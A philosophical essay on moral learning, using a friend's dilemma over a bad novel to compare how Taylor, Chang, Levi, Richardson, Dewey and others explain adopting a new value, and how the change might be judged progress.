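# How people learn new values when their existing ones leave a case unresolved, and how to test whether the new values are better

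## When a set of values leaves a case unresolved

Moral learning happens when people come to make choices by different values and regard the change as an improvement. It is a topic in both ethics, where philosophers ask how people should reason about what to do, and metaethics, where they ask what could make one moral view better than another. It often begins when someone faces a choice that their existing values don't settle.

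Clare has spent four years on a novel and asks her friend Tom what he thinks of it. Tom thinks it is bad, with wooden dialogue and a plot that runs out halfway through. He values honesty, which favours telling her so, and tact, which favours finding something kind to say and leaving the rest unsaid. He has lived by both for years and they have seldom conflicted, but they do now, and nothing else he cares about settles which one he should follow.

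### Values and working sets

Honesty and tact are values, meaning criteria that Tom uses in choosing and cares about for their own sake. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) uses a similar definition, which it credits to the philosopher Charles Taylor, for a survey meant to find values that AI systems could follow. In its example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend considers whether it is open and whether it allows the intimacy they look for in friendship. Both are criteria, but only the second is a value, because nobody cherishes a restaurant being open.

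Taylor's own distinction, in *Responsibility for Self* (1976), is between two ways of evaluating desires. In weak evaluation, someone puts off lunch to swim first so that he can enjoy both. In strong evaluation, someone refuses a cowardly act because it is base, whether or not it would keep him from anything else he wants. In *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, Meijer (2018) illustrates the difference by noting that a person who preferred vanilla ice cream yesterday can want strawberry today and disregard the old preference, but a person who noticed that he had stopped caring whether people drown could not dismiss the change in the same way. Meijer also points out that Taylor came to use strong evaluation for questions about a worthwhile life as well as for obligations. "Moral" therefore has a wide sense here, which includes the question of how to be a good friend to a bad novelist.

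One word can name several different values, so judging whether someone's values leave a case unresolved requires describing them precisely. Klingefjord and colleagues show that "honesty" can mean at least three things: qualifying a claim to fit the evidence, taking care over how the other person may misunderstand, and speaking in line with one's own sense of the truth even when that is hard. Tom's difficulty depends on which of these he lives by. If he mainly cares about fitting claims to evidence, he can tell Clare that he did not enjoy the book and that he rarely reads novels of this sort, which removes much of the conflict with tact. The conflict remains strong if he cares about speaking his mind.

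A working set is the set of values a person or group actually uses to make choices at a given time. The term comes from Meaning Labs, whose outline of moral learning draws on Taylor and two other philosophers of agency and choice, Ruth Chang and David Velleman. On this account, most people could not list their working set, but they mention values from it when they explain what they did. Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) ties a person's values more closely to what he would say makes a life good and defensible when he is calm and not deceiving himself. Watson grants that most people don't really have a fully articulate conception of the good.

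Meaning Labs notes that people also know of values they have never adopted. Tom may admire how an old teacher criticised his essays without ever having taken that approach with his friends. A value can therefore be new to a person's working set even if it is familiar to everyone else. An interviewer who asks people for their values may also collect some that they admire but do not live by.

### Conflicts, gaps and missing facts

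An unresolved case is a choice that the working set does not settle even when the person knows the relevant facts. Tom's case is a conflict, because values in his set favour different options and nothing in the set determines which prevails. In a gap, no value in the set favours any option over another. Medicine may offer an example. Klingefjord and colleagues observe that people who enter medicine or parenthood tend to develop values specific to it, such as informed consent in medicine. Suppose a new doctor could either decide on a treatment herself or lay the options before her patient, and both courses would be equally honest, kind and good for his health. If those are the only values she has brought with her, she has no basis for choosing between the two.

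Pure gaps, where none of a person's values apply, are probably rare, because most people value enough things that at least one bears on almost any choice. Even very new cases tend to turn out to be conflicts between values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* gives the example of contracts for surrogate motherhood, which are so new that people's moral perceptions of them are shaky. Someone who reasons from precedents would ask whether such a contract is more like other contracts for services or more like having a child within a marriage. People have views about both, and those views support different conclusions about surrogacy.

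Values can also clash without leaving a case unresolved. In W. D. Ross's example, as retold in the encyclopedia, a man who has promised to meet someone for lunch passes a boy drowning in a pond. Ross assumes that well-brought-up people would agree that the rescue comes first. If so, their values already rank the two duties in such a case. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, in occupied Paris, had a harder choice. He could stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French, and neither claim plainly overrode the other.

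Sartre concluded that the student had no reason that could decide the matter and could only choose. Taylor thinks the example counts against Sartre, because the student would have no dilemma if his own choice gave the two claims their force. He could simply declare that one of them no longer applied. Taylor's argument also helps to separate deciding from learning. Tom could make his choice by blurting something out, but the next friend with a manuscript would put him in the same position, because picking an option doesn't change his values.

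Other choices are hard only because facts are missing. Tom may not know whether Clare plans to send the book to agents next week or wrote it to amuse her children. If knowing this would make his decision easy, his values are already adequate. We can check by asking whether he would still be stuck if he had every relevant fact. The encyclopedia similarly distinguishes empirical learning, about what serves morally required ends, from strictly moral learning, about which ends or norms are morally required.

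Philosophers disagree about whether anyone needs strictly moral learning. On a utilitarian view, people already have the principle and have only facts left to learn. Kant holds that every rational being has access to the authority of the moral law, and that doubts about applying it concern subsidiary matters. Taylor objects that someone who claims to settle everything by the utilitarian criterion has avoided the question of whether to adopt it. Tom is stuck whoever is right. A single correct principle might settle his case, but he chooses by other values, and those leave it unresolved.

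In practice, though, there are always more facts that might be relevant, so a person can keep asking for them and put off admitting that none would help.

### How one set gives way to another

Meaning Labs describes moral learning in four steps:

1. People have a working set of values.
2. In a challenging circumstance they recognise that the set is inadequate.
3. They go through a period of learning, which moral emotions often drive.
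4. They arrive at a replacement set, which they recognise as an upgrade.

Meaning Labs calls this an idealized model. It leaves out habit, biological drives and decisions forced by circumstances, and Meaning Labs concedes that each of the philosophers it draws on would probably dispute parts of it. The model describes what a successful episode would look like, but it isn't evidence that such episodes are common.

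"Inadequate" in the second step covers more than unresolved cases. Taylor writes of cases in which people's present evaluations "recommend things which worry us". If Tom had ranked tact first, he might have praised the book without hesitation and then watched uneasily while Clare spent her savings on printing it. His values would have settled the case, but he would still have had reason to doubt them.

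The role of emotions in the third step is less clear. The encyclopedia raises the possibility that outrage is a fairly reliable detector of wrong acts, even new kinds, much as a trained chess player can recognise a threat in a position she has never seen. A person guided by emotion in a new case might be able to put the lesson into words afterwards. Suppose that Tom praises the book and later feels ashamed. His shame might be a response to something that neither honesty nor tact had led him to consider, such as what Clare was trying to become, or it might be left over from his upbringing. Taylor notes that people can keep feeling guilty about things that, on their deepest reflection, they judge to be perfectly all right. An emotion like Tom's therefore seems a good reason to reconsider the case, but not enough by itself to settle it.

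The encyclopedia also describes learning from the results of one's actions, which John Stuart Mill called "experiments in living". People try something and see whether it works. To learn more than how to get what they already want, they have to stay open about what counts as working. Tom might try being frank with one friend and discreet with another, and learn from the results what he had wanted frankness or discretion to achieve.

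Suppose he ends up caring about Clare's growth as a writer. Because of this, he waits until she can use the advice, tells her plainly about the dialogue, which she can fix, and keeps his guesses about her talent to himself. He has made an extension, meaning that he has added to his working set a value that settles a case the set left unresolved. If the new value includes honesty and tact and determines how they weigh against each other here, it is what Chang calls a more comprehensive value.

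Meaning Labs refers to a replacement set of values, which could differ from the old set in many ways. One way is extension, which keeps the old values and adds another. Tom, for example, still needs plain honesty when he fills in his tax return.

### Changes that resemble extension

A person can apply an old value to a new case. Taylor's examples are asking whether it would be honest to use an income tax loophole or to smuggle a radio into the country. The person asking treats the word "honest" as beyond challenge and works out what it implies. The answer may surprise him, but his values haven't changed.

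Tom could also have made a value more specific. He might have decided that honesty forbids him to say what he believes is false but allows him to keep quiet. He could then have truthfully praised the one good chapter, which would have resolved the conflict without a new value. According to the encyclopedia, people often revise their moral views this way, by giving a narrower or more abstract interpretation of a norm they already had. Whenever a conflict disappears, either specification or extension could be the explanation.

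Reweighting keeps the same values but changes their order. Suppose a medical researcher knows that caring for the sick person in front of her would take resources from research that might help many others later. She has always put the research first, but after a patient dies, she begins to put patient care first, while still weighing the same considerations as before.

Finally, people abandon values, though the feelings that came with those values can remain. Watson describes a man raised to avoid divorce in all cases. He may come to see no justification for staying married and stop following the old rule, but still feel an aversion to divorce.

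These changes are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Taylor compares value words to colour words, which people understand by contrast with one another, so a new term alters the sense of the existing ones. Once Tom cares about Clare's growth, saying nothing about the dialogue may start to look to him like neglect rather than tact. Even an extension that removes nothing from the set is therefore likely to change the values closest to the new one. A researcher who learns only that someone now names a value he did not name before cannot yet tell which kind of change took place.

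### Local and global progress

Moral progress is an improvement in values, norms or conduct. It is local if Tom's new set of values is better than his old one, and global if humanity has improved over its history. Albersmeier (2022), in *The Concept of Moral Progress*, reports the main objection to global claims, that the evidence does not determine whether they are true. Critics first raised this objection against grand theories of history such as those of Hegel and Marx, but it also applies to more modest claims about centuries of improvement. It is also hard to say who has progressed over a long period, since the people alive at the end are not the people who were alive at the start. Defenders of the global view answer that only a long stretch of history lets anyone tell a trend from a lucky period.

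That answer also applies, to some extent, to individual lives. Albersmeier counts a change as progress only if it lasts for some minimum time, though it need not be permanent. If Tom drops his new concern before the next manuscript arrives, he was kind for an afternoon, but the change was probably too brief to count as progress.

"Local" can also refer to a part of morality. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams holds that progress happens in fairly narrow domains and that a gain in one may bring a loss in another. Tom, for example, might become a better critic but a worse husband. Some critics find this view odd because they expect a judgement of progress to take everything into account. Saying that Tom's new values are better for cases like Clare's leaves open whether he has become worse in other ways. It seems wiser to defend that narrow claim than to guess that his new values are better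 overall.

Judging whether an extension improved a working set requires a local comparison of two sets, usually in one person, over a definite range of cases. The result does not depend on the direction of history and reveals little about it. Recent philosophy also tends to treat progress as local. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on progress describes an emerging consensus on a modest idea of progress as possible, open-ended, local and non-linear. *The dynamics of moral progress* defends the stronger thesis that moral progress is always local, without assuming moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Klingefjord and colleagues, following Taylor, likewise treat moral learning as a step from one set of values to the next that needs no universal rule.

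Tom will say that he now sees the matter better. But a man who had only learned to flatter more skilfully, and called it kindness, might say the same just as sincerely. Taylor stresses that people's deepest evaluations leave a lot of room for self-deception. Tom's confidence therefore doesn't settle what makes the new set of values better than the old one, or how he or anyone else could tell.

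## How a new value can settle what the old ones could not

### Scoring three replies

Suppose Tom is considering three replies to Clare and scores each out of ten for honesty and tact. A blunt reply that the novel is bad gets 9 for honesty and 2 for tact. An evasive reply that praises only the one good chapter gets 3 and 8. A frank but careful reply that shows her where the dialogue goes wrong and how she might fix it gets 7 and 6. The scores are arbitrary, and honesty can't really be measured in units, but they let us check exactly what another value would add.

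The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) points out that a list of objectives leaves open how to compare the options, so Tom needs a rule as well as scores. The least controversial rule is dominance, under which one option beats another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Anyone can accept this rule without deciding whether honesty matters more than tact. But none of Tom's replies beats another under it, because in each pair one reply is more honest and the other is more tactful.

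Now suppose he comes to care about Clare's growth as a writer, and scores the replies for that too.

| Reply | Honesty | Tact | Clare's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Evasive | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Frank but careful | 7 | 6 | 8 |

The frank reply scores much higher on growth than the other two, but it still beats neither, because the blunt reply is more honest and the evasive one more tactful. To beat the blunt reply, the frank one must be at least as good on every value, and no change in the growth scores can make up for its being less honest. The same reasoning applies to any number of options and values, so under dominance an added value can never settle a conflict.

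A new value can decide between options that the old values rate equally. Suppose Tom has decided to be frank with Clare and could either talk to her over coffee or write her a letter. He gives both options 7 for honesty and 6 for tact. If he then also considers her growth, and coffee is better for it because she can ask questions, coffee beats the letter. In the same way, informed consent can break the new doctor's tie between choosing a treatment herself and laying out the options.

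Fliege (2006), in *The Effects of Adding Objectives to an Optimisation Problem*, proved in general that adding an objective can cause a previously unbeaten option to be beaten only if another option ties with it on all the old objectives and does better on the new one.

Adding a value can even unsettle a choice that the old values had settled. *Do Additional Objectives Make a Problem Harder?* (Brockhoff, Klein and colleagues, 2007) gives an example in which one option scores 2 and 3 and so beats another that scores 1 and 2. When a third objective is added, on which the beaten option scores 3 and the winner 2, neither beats the other. The paper also cites a proof that the number of incomparable options grows with the number of randomly generated objectives. Someone who kept acquiring values and chose only by dominance would therefore tend to find more and more choices hard.

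This assumes that the old scores, the available replies and the rule of comparison stay fixed. To settle a conflict, a new value must change at least one of them, and philosophers who have tried to explain how this happens disagree about which one changes.

### A further criterion

In *Hard Choices* (1986), Isaac Levi denies that people always have a single ranking of their values. They often have to choose before they have balanced one value against another, and Levi argues that a rational choice then only has to be what he calls admissible, rather than the best one.

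We can see which replies are admissible for Tom by dividing the total weight between honesty and tact and adding up each reply's weighted scores.

| Reply | Honesty 25%, tact 75% | Honesty 50%, tact 50% | Honesty 75%, tact 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 3.75 | 5.5 | 7.25 |
| Evasive | 6.75 | 5.5 | 4.25 |
| Frank but careful | 6.25 | 6.5 | 6.75 |

The frank reply is best when honesty gets between one third and two thirds of the weight. The blunt reply is best above that range, and the evasive reply is best below it. An option is admissible if it is best on at least one weighting that Tom hasn't ruled out, so if he hasn't ruled out any, all three replies are admissible. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* gives a more general condition, that an admissible option must maximise expected utility for at least one permissible pairing of a probability function with a utility function.

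Tom can now ask which of the admissible replies does most for Clare's growth, and the answer is the frank one. The same growth scores settled nothing when growth was a third column alongside honesty and tact. They settle the choice now because Tom considers growth only after he has applied honesty and tact.

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) builds the same structure into a method robots could use to choose plans. The method ranks sets of values and uses a lower set only when the higher ones don't settle which plan is better. Without a ranking, a plan that spares a human life but leaves a door open would count as no better than one that shuts the door and kills someone.

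Levi's test excludes some compromises that dominance would allow. *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006) uses the example of a disagreement about the Iraq War. Tony would rather leave at once, George would rather stay, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. They disagree about probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same when people disagree about the weights of values. If the compromise lies less than halfway from the worst option to the best on both men's scales, no average of their views makes it best, so Levi excludes it. Tom's frank reply lies two thirds of the way up both scales, so it passes. A mumbled compromise scoring 5 and 4 would fail even if the blunt and evasive replies were the only alternatives, although neither of them dominates it.

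The frank reply survives only because Levi counts every average of the two extreme weightings as permissible. He reports that some decision theorists resist this requirement. If Tom considered only the two extremes, all honesty and all tact, the frank reply would be best on neither and would drop out before he considered growth. The blunt reply would then win on growth, by 4 to 2, so whether averages count as permissible can change which reply Clare hears.

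The two-stage method is attractive partly because it leaves earlier verdicts unchanged, since the new criterion chooses only among options that the old values already allow. The method also suits someone who has to answer before the conflict is resolved, as Tom does if Clare is sitting across the table waiting for his reply.

Considering Clare's growth settles which reply Tom should choose, but honesty and tact still conflict afterwards. Any criterion that ranks the admissible replies, even a preference for the shortest, would have settled the case equally well. Tom presumably thinks Clare's growth is a better basis for choosing than brevity, but Levi's procedure doesn't explain why. So the fact that a value settles a case can't be much of an argument for it.

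### A value that includes the others

Ruth Chang's account starts from the connection between the values. In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) asks what makes one option better than another once everything relevant counts. She sets aside cases in which dominance gives the answer, because nobody then needs to know how the values compare. She also sets aside stipulations, such as deciding that a good evening is one part higher learning to two parts puerile humour. Tom could likewise decree that honesty gets half the weight, which would settle his case in favour of the frank reply, but he couldn't be right or wrong about that weight.

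In the remaining cases, Chang argues, the competing values are parts of a more comprehensive value, which determines how they relate in the circumstances. One value is part of another if having the first helps constitute having the second. Philosophical talent, for example, includes originality and clarity. The nature of philosophical talent explains why a very original candidate with slightly unclear prose can be better than a clear one with few ideas.

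A comprehensive value for Tom might be respect for the person he is talking to. Being honest with Clare is part of respecting her, and so is being tactful. He can then ask what respect requires in her situation, and the answer can vary:

- If Clare wants help with another draft, honesty and tact might count about equally, and the frank reply wins.
- If she is about to spend her savings on printing the book and has asked for a plain verdict, honesty might get three quarters of the weight. The blunt reply then wins.
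- If she has come straight from a funeral and isn't really asking for criticism, tact might get three quarters, and Tom should be evasive until next week.

A fixed ranking of honesty over tact could not produce all these answers. Chang also allows for relations other than weights, such as one value trumping or cancelling another. For example, a friend's respect for Clare might rule out a cutting joke, no matter how truthful it was.

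Chang argues for comprehensive values mainly by criticizing the alternatives. The simplest alternative is that values just relate to each other as they do, much as physical forces interact. Chang objects that this leaves far too many facts unexplained. The low price of a sandwich matters a good deal against the healthiness of the broccoli if someone has twenty dollars, a little less if they have thirty, and less again if they have fifty. On the simple view, each of these is a separate basic fact about value.

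The relation between two values can also reverse when nothing about the immediate choice has changed. Suppose only you can save a child in Bangkok from an unpleasant death, at some sacrifice to yourself. Normally, the greater the sacrifice, the less the duty to help counts against it. Chang then asks us to imagine a world where no one has ever gone beyond their duty, and which a meteor will destroy right after your decision. What matters there might be that someone goes beyond their duty once, in which case a greater sacrifice would make the duty count for more. The example is far-fetched, but it suggests that something has to determine what matters before the values can be weighed.

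Chang argues that a principle or a purpose can settle such a case only by relying on a value. A committee can't decide whether to prefer originality or historical sensitivity just from the purpose of appointing a philosopher. It can decide from the purpose of getting the best philosopher, but only because that purpose brings in the value of philosophical talent. Similarly, if Tom tells himself to be a good friend, he gets an answer only to the extent that he understands what is good in a friend.

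Comprehensive values often have no name. Chang adds in *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* that this is typical of the ones that combine moral and prudential concerns, and that it makes them easy to overlook. It also raises the worry that people could invent a nameless value whenever they wanted a particular verdict. She calls such inventions "Frankenstein" values and offers a test. Nobody would know how to choose between a corkscrew, a quadratic equation and a plate of sea urchin sushi by their usefulness, beauty and taste. Someone who announced that the equation's beauty counted ten times as much as the sushi's taste would only be stipulating it.

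With a real comprehensive value, people can be wrong about how much weight each of its components should get. Chang's example is the Miss America pageant, whose scoring formula may be an attempt to capture a dated notion of femininity. If a judge who said that poise in a swimsuit should count for 90 percent would be getting that notion wrong, then there is a real notion behind the formula. Similarly, a friend who claimed that respect for Clare means never telling her anything unwelcome would have misunderstood respect. This seems the most useful part of the account for testing a new value, because it requires the value to have implications that its owner can get wrong.

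Chang admits that she cannot say what holds such a value together. She compares it to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle and calls the question a mystery, but says it also arises for familiar values like beauty. Okapal takes her to claim that each choice situation has a single value that indicates the rational choice. In *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values*, he objects to her arguments that rival accounts need such a value. Even if he is right, some comprehensive values may exist, and philosophical talent looks like one. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that a further value can show when to put honesty ahead of tact, which requires only that some such values exist.

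Tom's comprehensive value is less clearly new. Chang imagines two secretaries in 1950, Ann and Betty, who meet at the water cooler and compare how their bosses behave. They agree that demanding sexual favours in exchange for keeping a job is worse than running an office that treats predatory behaviour as a joke, but they disagree about lesser offences. The term "sexual harassment" doesn't exist yet, but Chang thinks they are already judging by what it names. The term would give them a name for something they could already apply, at least in the clear cases. If Tom has always adjusted his honesty to what respect for his friends requires, he too has only put an old value into words. If he really was stuck, and the idea of respect lets him decide, he has made an extension.

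Chang also separates two mistakes. A professor who thinks only of his own enjoyment in talking to a student has failed to see that the student's needs matter, while another may see that they matter but give them too little weight. Clare's growth could help Tom avoid either mistake. It might be a consideration he had missed, or it might help him judge how much weight to give the ones he already had.

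### Narrower values and new norms

In *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), the philosopher Henry Richardson argues that people who balance one norm against another often cannot explain why one outweighs the other. He proposes that they instead make the norms more specific by adding clauses about who should act, towards whom, when and how. Whatever satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the original, with some allowance for exceptions, and the added clauses must be relevant to the original.

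In the scored model this changes the old scores. If Tom decides that honesty allows him to keep quiet, then the evasive reply, which praises the one good chapter, is honest, and its honesty score might rise from 3 to 9. It would then score 9 and 8 and beat both of the other replies by dominance, so Tom would not need a third value or weights.

This is suspiciously easy, because Tom has removed the conflict by narrowing what honesty requires just when being honest was about to be hard for him. Richardson's safeguard is coherence. A specification is justified if, on reflection, it fits better than the alternatives with the rest of what the person believes and cares about. Tom could ask whether he would accept the narrower norm from a doctor who told him only about the healthy kidney. He probably wouldn't. He might then try a specification that requires him to mention any fault the other person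 can still correct, which favours the frank reply. If he adopts it only because it serves the purpose of honesty, he has made the old value more exact, but if he adopts it because he now cares whether Clare improves, he has probably added a new value as well.

Richardson later went further. *Articulating the Moral Community* (2018) argues that where morality is indeterminate, the moral community, meaning all persons, can introduce new norms. First, people who have duties towards one another work out in good faith what those duties require in their situation. Others then take up their solution, which becomes a norm for everyone once people have converged on it and accepted it on reflection.

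Imagine that Clare belongs to a writing group whose members can't agree on what they owe one another as readers. They settle on naming the faults a writer can fix and offering no opinion about her talent unless she asks. Other groups copy the practice, and eventually most people who show each other manuscripts expect it and think it right. On Richardson's view, Tom would by then be bound by a norm that didn't bind readers a generation earlier, and those who acted differently back then made no mistake, because the question did not yet have a right answer.

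This claim is stronger than Chang's, because she thinks Ann and Betty's judgements were already correct or incorrect before anyone had a name for sexual harassment. It also faces a difficulty that hers avoids, which is that people who can't find an answer have trouble telling whether morality has no answer or they have failed to find it. Someone who believes morality always has an answer will regard the writing group's norm as a guess, perhaps a good one. Richardson limits the harm such a mistake could do by holding that a community cannot use this power to permit what was already wrong. If people widely agreed to flatter rich novelists in return for dinners, the practice would not become a moral norm just because everybody had got used to it.

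A norm isn't automatically a value, either, since Tom might follow the group's practice only to avoid a row.

### A value as a hypothesis

John Dewey, the American pragmatist, would have asked why the options and the scores should stay fixed while Tom deliberates. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he holds that people examine their values when something is the matter, such as a lack or a conflict. As long as habit works, they have no reason to. He models their reflection on inquiry in general, which he had broken into steps in *How We Think* (1910). Applied to Tom, it would go roughly like this:

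1. Tom feels a difficulty. Clare has asked her question and he doesn't know what to say.
2. He works out what the difficulty is. At first he thinks he is afraid of upsetting her. Then he notices that he would mind just as much if she took his praise calmly and printed the book.
3. A possible solution occurs to him, which is to treat her growth as a writer as the thing that matters.
4. He reasons out what this would involve. It implies saying something about the dialogue, and it also implies finding out whether she means to write another book.
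5. He observes what happens when he acts on it, and he keeps the idea, changes it or gives it up.

The new value is therefore a hypothesis about how to resolve the situation, and Tom can be wrong about it. Much of the testing happens in imagination. *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) describes deliberation as a dramatic rehearsal of competing lines of action, in which a person can discover that an outcome repels him without living through it. Trying the value in practice is a much harsher test, but Tom would learn the result only after Clare had heard the reply.

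Inquiry can also change the list of replies. While working out what the problem is, Tom may think of asking Clare what kind of reading she wants before he gives any opinion. If that scored 9 and 8, it would beat all three of his original replies, and the conflict would have arisen because he hadn't thought of it sooner. Dewey thought it was a general mistake to choose an end before considering the means. He illustrates this with Charles Lamb's story about people who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down a house whenever they want more. Nobody who considered the loss of the house would value the pork as they do. Tom would be making a similar mistake if he wanted Clare to improve no matter what, even if it ended their friendship.

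Dewey's main difficulty is saying when a situation has been resolved. If it is enough that the unease goes away, flattery resolves Tom's situation very well. Dewey would reply that the consequences for Clare and for the friendship count too, and that flattery tends to create further problems. But Tom needs values to decide which consequences are problems. The most plausible defence is that he can rely on his other values while he tests this one, and test those later. This makes inquiry possible, but it isn't neutral, because if his other values are thoroughly corrupt, he could use them to approve a corrupt new one.

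An inquiry of this kind may turn up a missing fact, a better reply or a more exact idea of honesty instead of a new value. Dewey's account explains the most about how someone might come to have a new value, but the least about how that value fits together with the old ones.

### Commitment in place of discovery

Chang's own work on parity gives a reason to doubt the assumption made so far, that once Tom has the right value, it will favour one of his replies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's example of a choice between a legal and a musical career, neither of which seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Raz concludes that the careers are incommensurable.

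Chang instead proposes that items like the two careers are on a par. She had already argued in her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), that bearers of value are never incomparable. In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, she explains that parity means giving up the view that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only possibilities.

The scored model gives a rough idea of how this could affect Tom. Suppose that respect for Clare determines honesty's share only to between 30 and 40 percent. At 30 percent the evasive reply wins by 6.5 to 6.3, and at 40 percent the frank one wins by 6.4 to 6.0. If the frank reply is made slightly kinder, so that its tact rises from 6 to 6.2, the evasive reply still wins at 30 percent. A range of weights is closer to Levi's picture than to Chang's, since Chang regards parity as a further way two things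 can compare, not as an unsettled weighting. But on either view, a comprehensive value can apply to a case and still not decide it.

According to Chang's *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), when the reasons Tom's situation gives him do not settle what to do, he can commit himself. He does this by putting his will behind one of the considerations, which creates a new reason for him. He might commit to being the friend who tells people the truth about their work. Unlike Sartre's student, who has nothing to guide him and can only choose, Tom commits within limits that respect has already set, so his commitment could not give him a reason to mock the book at a party.

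On this view, Tom doesn't need a new value to make the present choice, but he may gain one from it. If he keeps his commitment with the next few friends and comes to care about it for its own sake, it has joined his working set. He has then extended the set without discovering anything. That matters for any claim that he has improved, since an equally thoughtful friend could have committed to gentleness and ended up no worse. Asking Tom about such a friend might show which kind of change he went through. If he thinks the friend has missed something, he believes he made a discovery. If he says "that's just not how I am", commitment seems the better description. He could be mistaken, and people tend to regard their own commitments as insights.

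Two options that are on a par may feel much the same to Tom as two options whose ranking depends on a value he hasn't thought of yet, so parity shouldn't be the first explanation for every hard choice. It seems reasonable for him to look for such a value first, within the time he has, and to commit to one of the options if he doesn't find it.

### What is left over after the best choice

Suppose Tom gives the frank reply and it is the best one. Clare thanks him, then cries in the car. Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that even the better choice in a moral conflict may leave what he called a remainder. A person who decides which of two conflicting beliefs is true gives up the other. But when he ought to do each of two things and can't do both, doing one doesn't remove the claim of the other. Williams's example is Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that the Greek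 fleet can sail. He may lie awake over it without being confused, even if he believes he acted for the best.

None of the accounts above has to deny this. A comprehensive value can determine how much tact counts without reducing it to nothing, and the frank reply still scores only 6 on tact. But Williams shows that someone might want more from a new value than a way to settle what to do. If Tom hoped that caring about Clare's growth would let him be frank without hurting anyone, no value could have given him that. His regret would be only weak evidence that he chose badly. If he felt no regret, he might have resolved the conflict, or he might have stopped caring whether he hurts people.

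In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus questions whether a conflict between values shows that anything is wrong with them. She calls a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which everyone could obey all of them. Tom's values pass this test because he could have been both honest and tactful if Clare had written a good novel. His conflict comes from the quality of the novel, so he can't infer from the conflict that his values contain a contradiction that a new value must repair.

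Marcus concluded from this that, since dilemmas depend on circumstances, people have reason to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer of them arise. Tom could let it be known that he never reads his friends' manuscripts, and writers could send their drafts to paid readers outside their social circle. Both measures would spare Tom the conflict without changing his values of honesty and tact. But they come too late for Clare, and Tom might reasonably think that a friendship loses more than it gains if friends never show each other their work.

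She also gives a case that an additional value seems unlikely to improve. Identical twins are in danger, and a rescuer can save only one. The only value at stake, the importance of saving a life, supports both rescues equally. Chang treats such conflicts as a limiting case in which the comprehensive value is simply that value. A rule of saving the firstborn would settle the matter, but a rescuer who came to value that rule for its own sake would hardly have learned anything about morality. He would do better to toss a coin, and he would still have reason to grieve for the twin he did not save.

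## Arguments that the change is progress

Tom has come to care about Clare's growth as a writer, and he gives her the frank reply. Whether his values have improved seems to depend on which values he uses to judge. His reply looks right by his new value, but the same would be true of almost any new value he acted on. If he had come to care about being liked, he would now see his old honesty as clumsy and consider the change an improvement.

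The circularity objection is that judging the change by the earlier values misses whatever is new, while judging it by the later ones assumes what was supposed to be shown. Theorists can make the same mistake on a larger scale. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell describe the temptation to argue for certain moral principles and then define progress in terms of them. A liberal who does this will measure the world's progress by how liberal it has become.

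### Judging the move from one view to another

Charles Taylor offers a solution in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989). He notes that students who discuss moral disputes soon ask for "criteria", meaning considerations that are enough to show which side is right and that both sides have to accept, however clear and wholehearted they are about their own view. In a deep dispute, nothing meets both conditions, because one side rejects any consideration strong enough to settle the matter.

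Taylor replies that people are seldom so clear and wholehearted. Even the Nazis did not defend murder as such, but claimed that their victims were not really human, had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger to everyone else. These excuses only make sense if the people offering them still accept some ban on killing, and they don't hold up when anyone examines them calmly. Showing this is what Taylor calls an ad hominem argument, meaning one that starts from something the other person already accepts and cannot give up with a clear head, rather than a personal attack.

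One objection is that being committed to something does not make it good. A smoker who can't stop wanting cigarettes has no duty to smoke. Taylor agrees, and answers with his distinction between weak and strong evaluation. The argument has to show that a person's judgements about what is worth wanting already presuppose the commitment, not just that the person can't help wanting something.

Taylor combines this with the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that we can compare two views by examining the move from one to the other. We usually compare things by scoring each one separately, as when one football team beats another by three goals to two. A transition argument tries to show that moving from one view to another is a gain even if nobody can score either view against an outside standard. Taylor describes three forms of this argument, which we should assess separately because they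 rely on different facts.

### Explaining the earlier view's failures

Aristotelian physics held that nothing moves without a mover. This made it hard to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. Philosophers at Padua and elsewhere looked for something that could keep pushing the ball, but never found it. Galileo's theory of motion removed the puzzle by treating continued motion as normal, which meant it no longer needed a cause.

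Taylor grants that Galileo's approach now has a far better record with the facts. But it also explains why the Aristotelians were in difficulty and why their repairs failed, because they were looking for a mover that did not exist. The Aristotelians had no comparable explanation of Galileo. We can therefore describe the move from Aristotle to Galileo as a gain in understanding more plausibly than a move in the other direction.

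MacIntyre had developed this idea in *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science* (1977). The essay responds in part to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whose work had led some readers to conclude that nobody can rationally compare rival scientific outlooks. It starts with ordinary people, such as a man who believed his employers valued him highly until they suddenly fired him. MacIntyre argues that people resolve such a crisis by constructing a new narrative. He also discusses Hamlet, who comes home to find he no longer understands the Danish court. MacIntyre says Hamlet's new narrative must explain both how he could intelligibly have held his original beliefs and how they could have misled him so badly.

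A narrative can easily explain why an old belief was reasonable but not what it missed, or the reverse. For example, the man who lost his job might say that anyone would have believed what he did, or that he was a fool. He might explain both by recalling that his managers praised him warmly every year and then noticing that they praised everybody.

Tom can try to give a similar account. He had relied on honesty and tact because truthful and kind replies usually do his friends some good. With Clare, honesty and tact conflicted, and both the blunt reply and the evasive one seemed wrong to him because neither would have helped her much with the next draft. So his new value explains a difficulty he had already felt.

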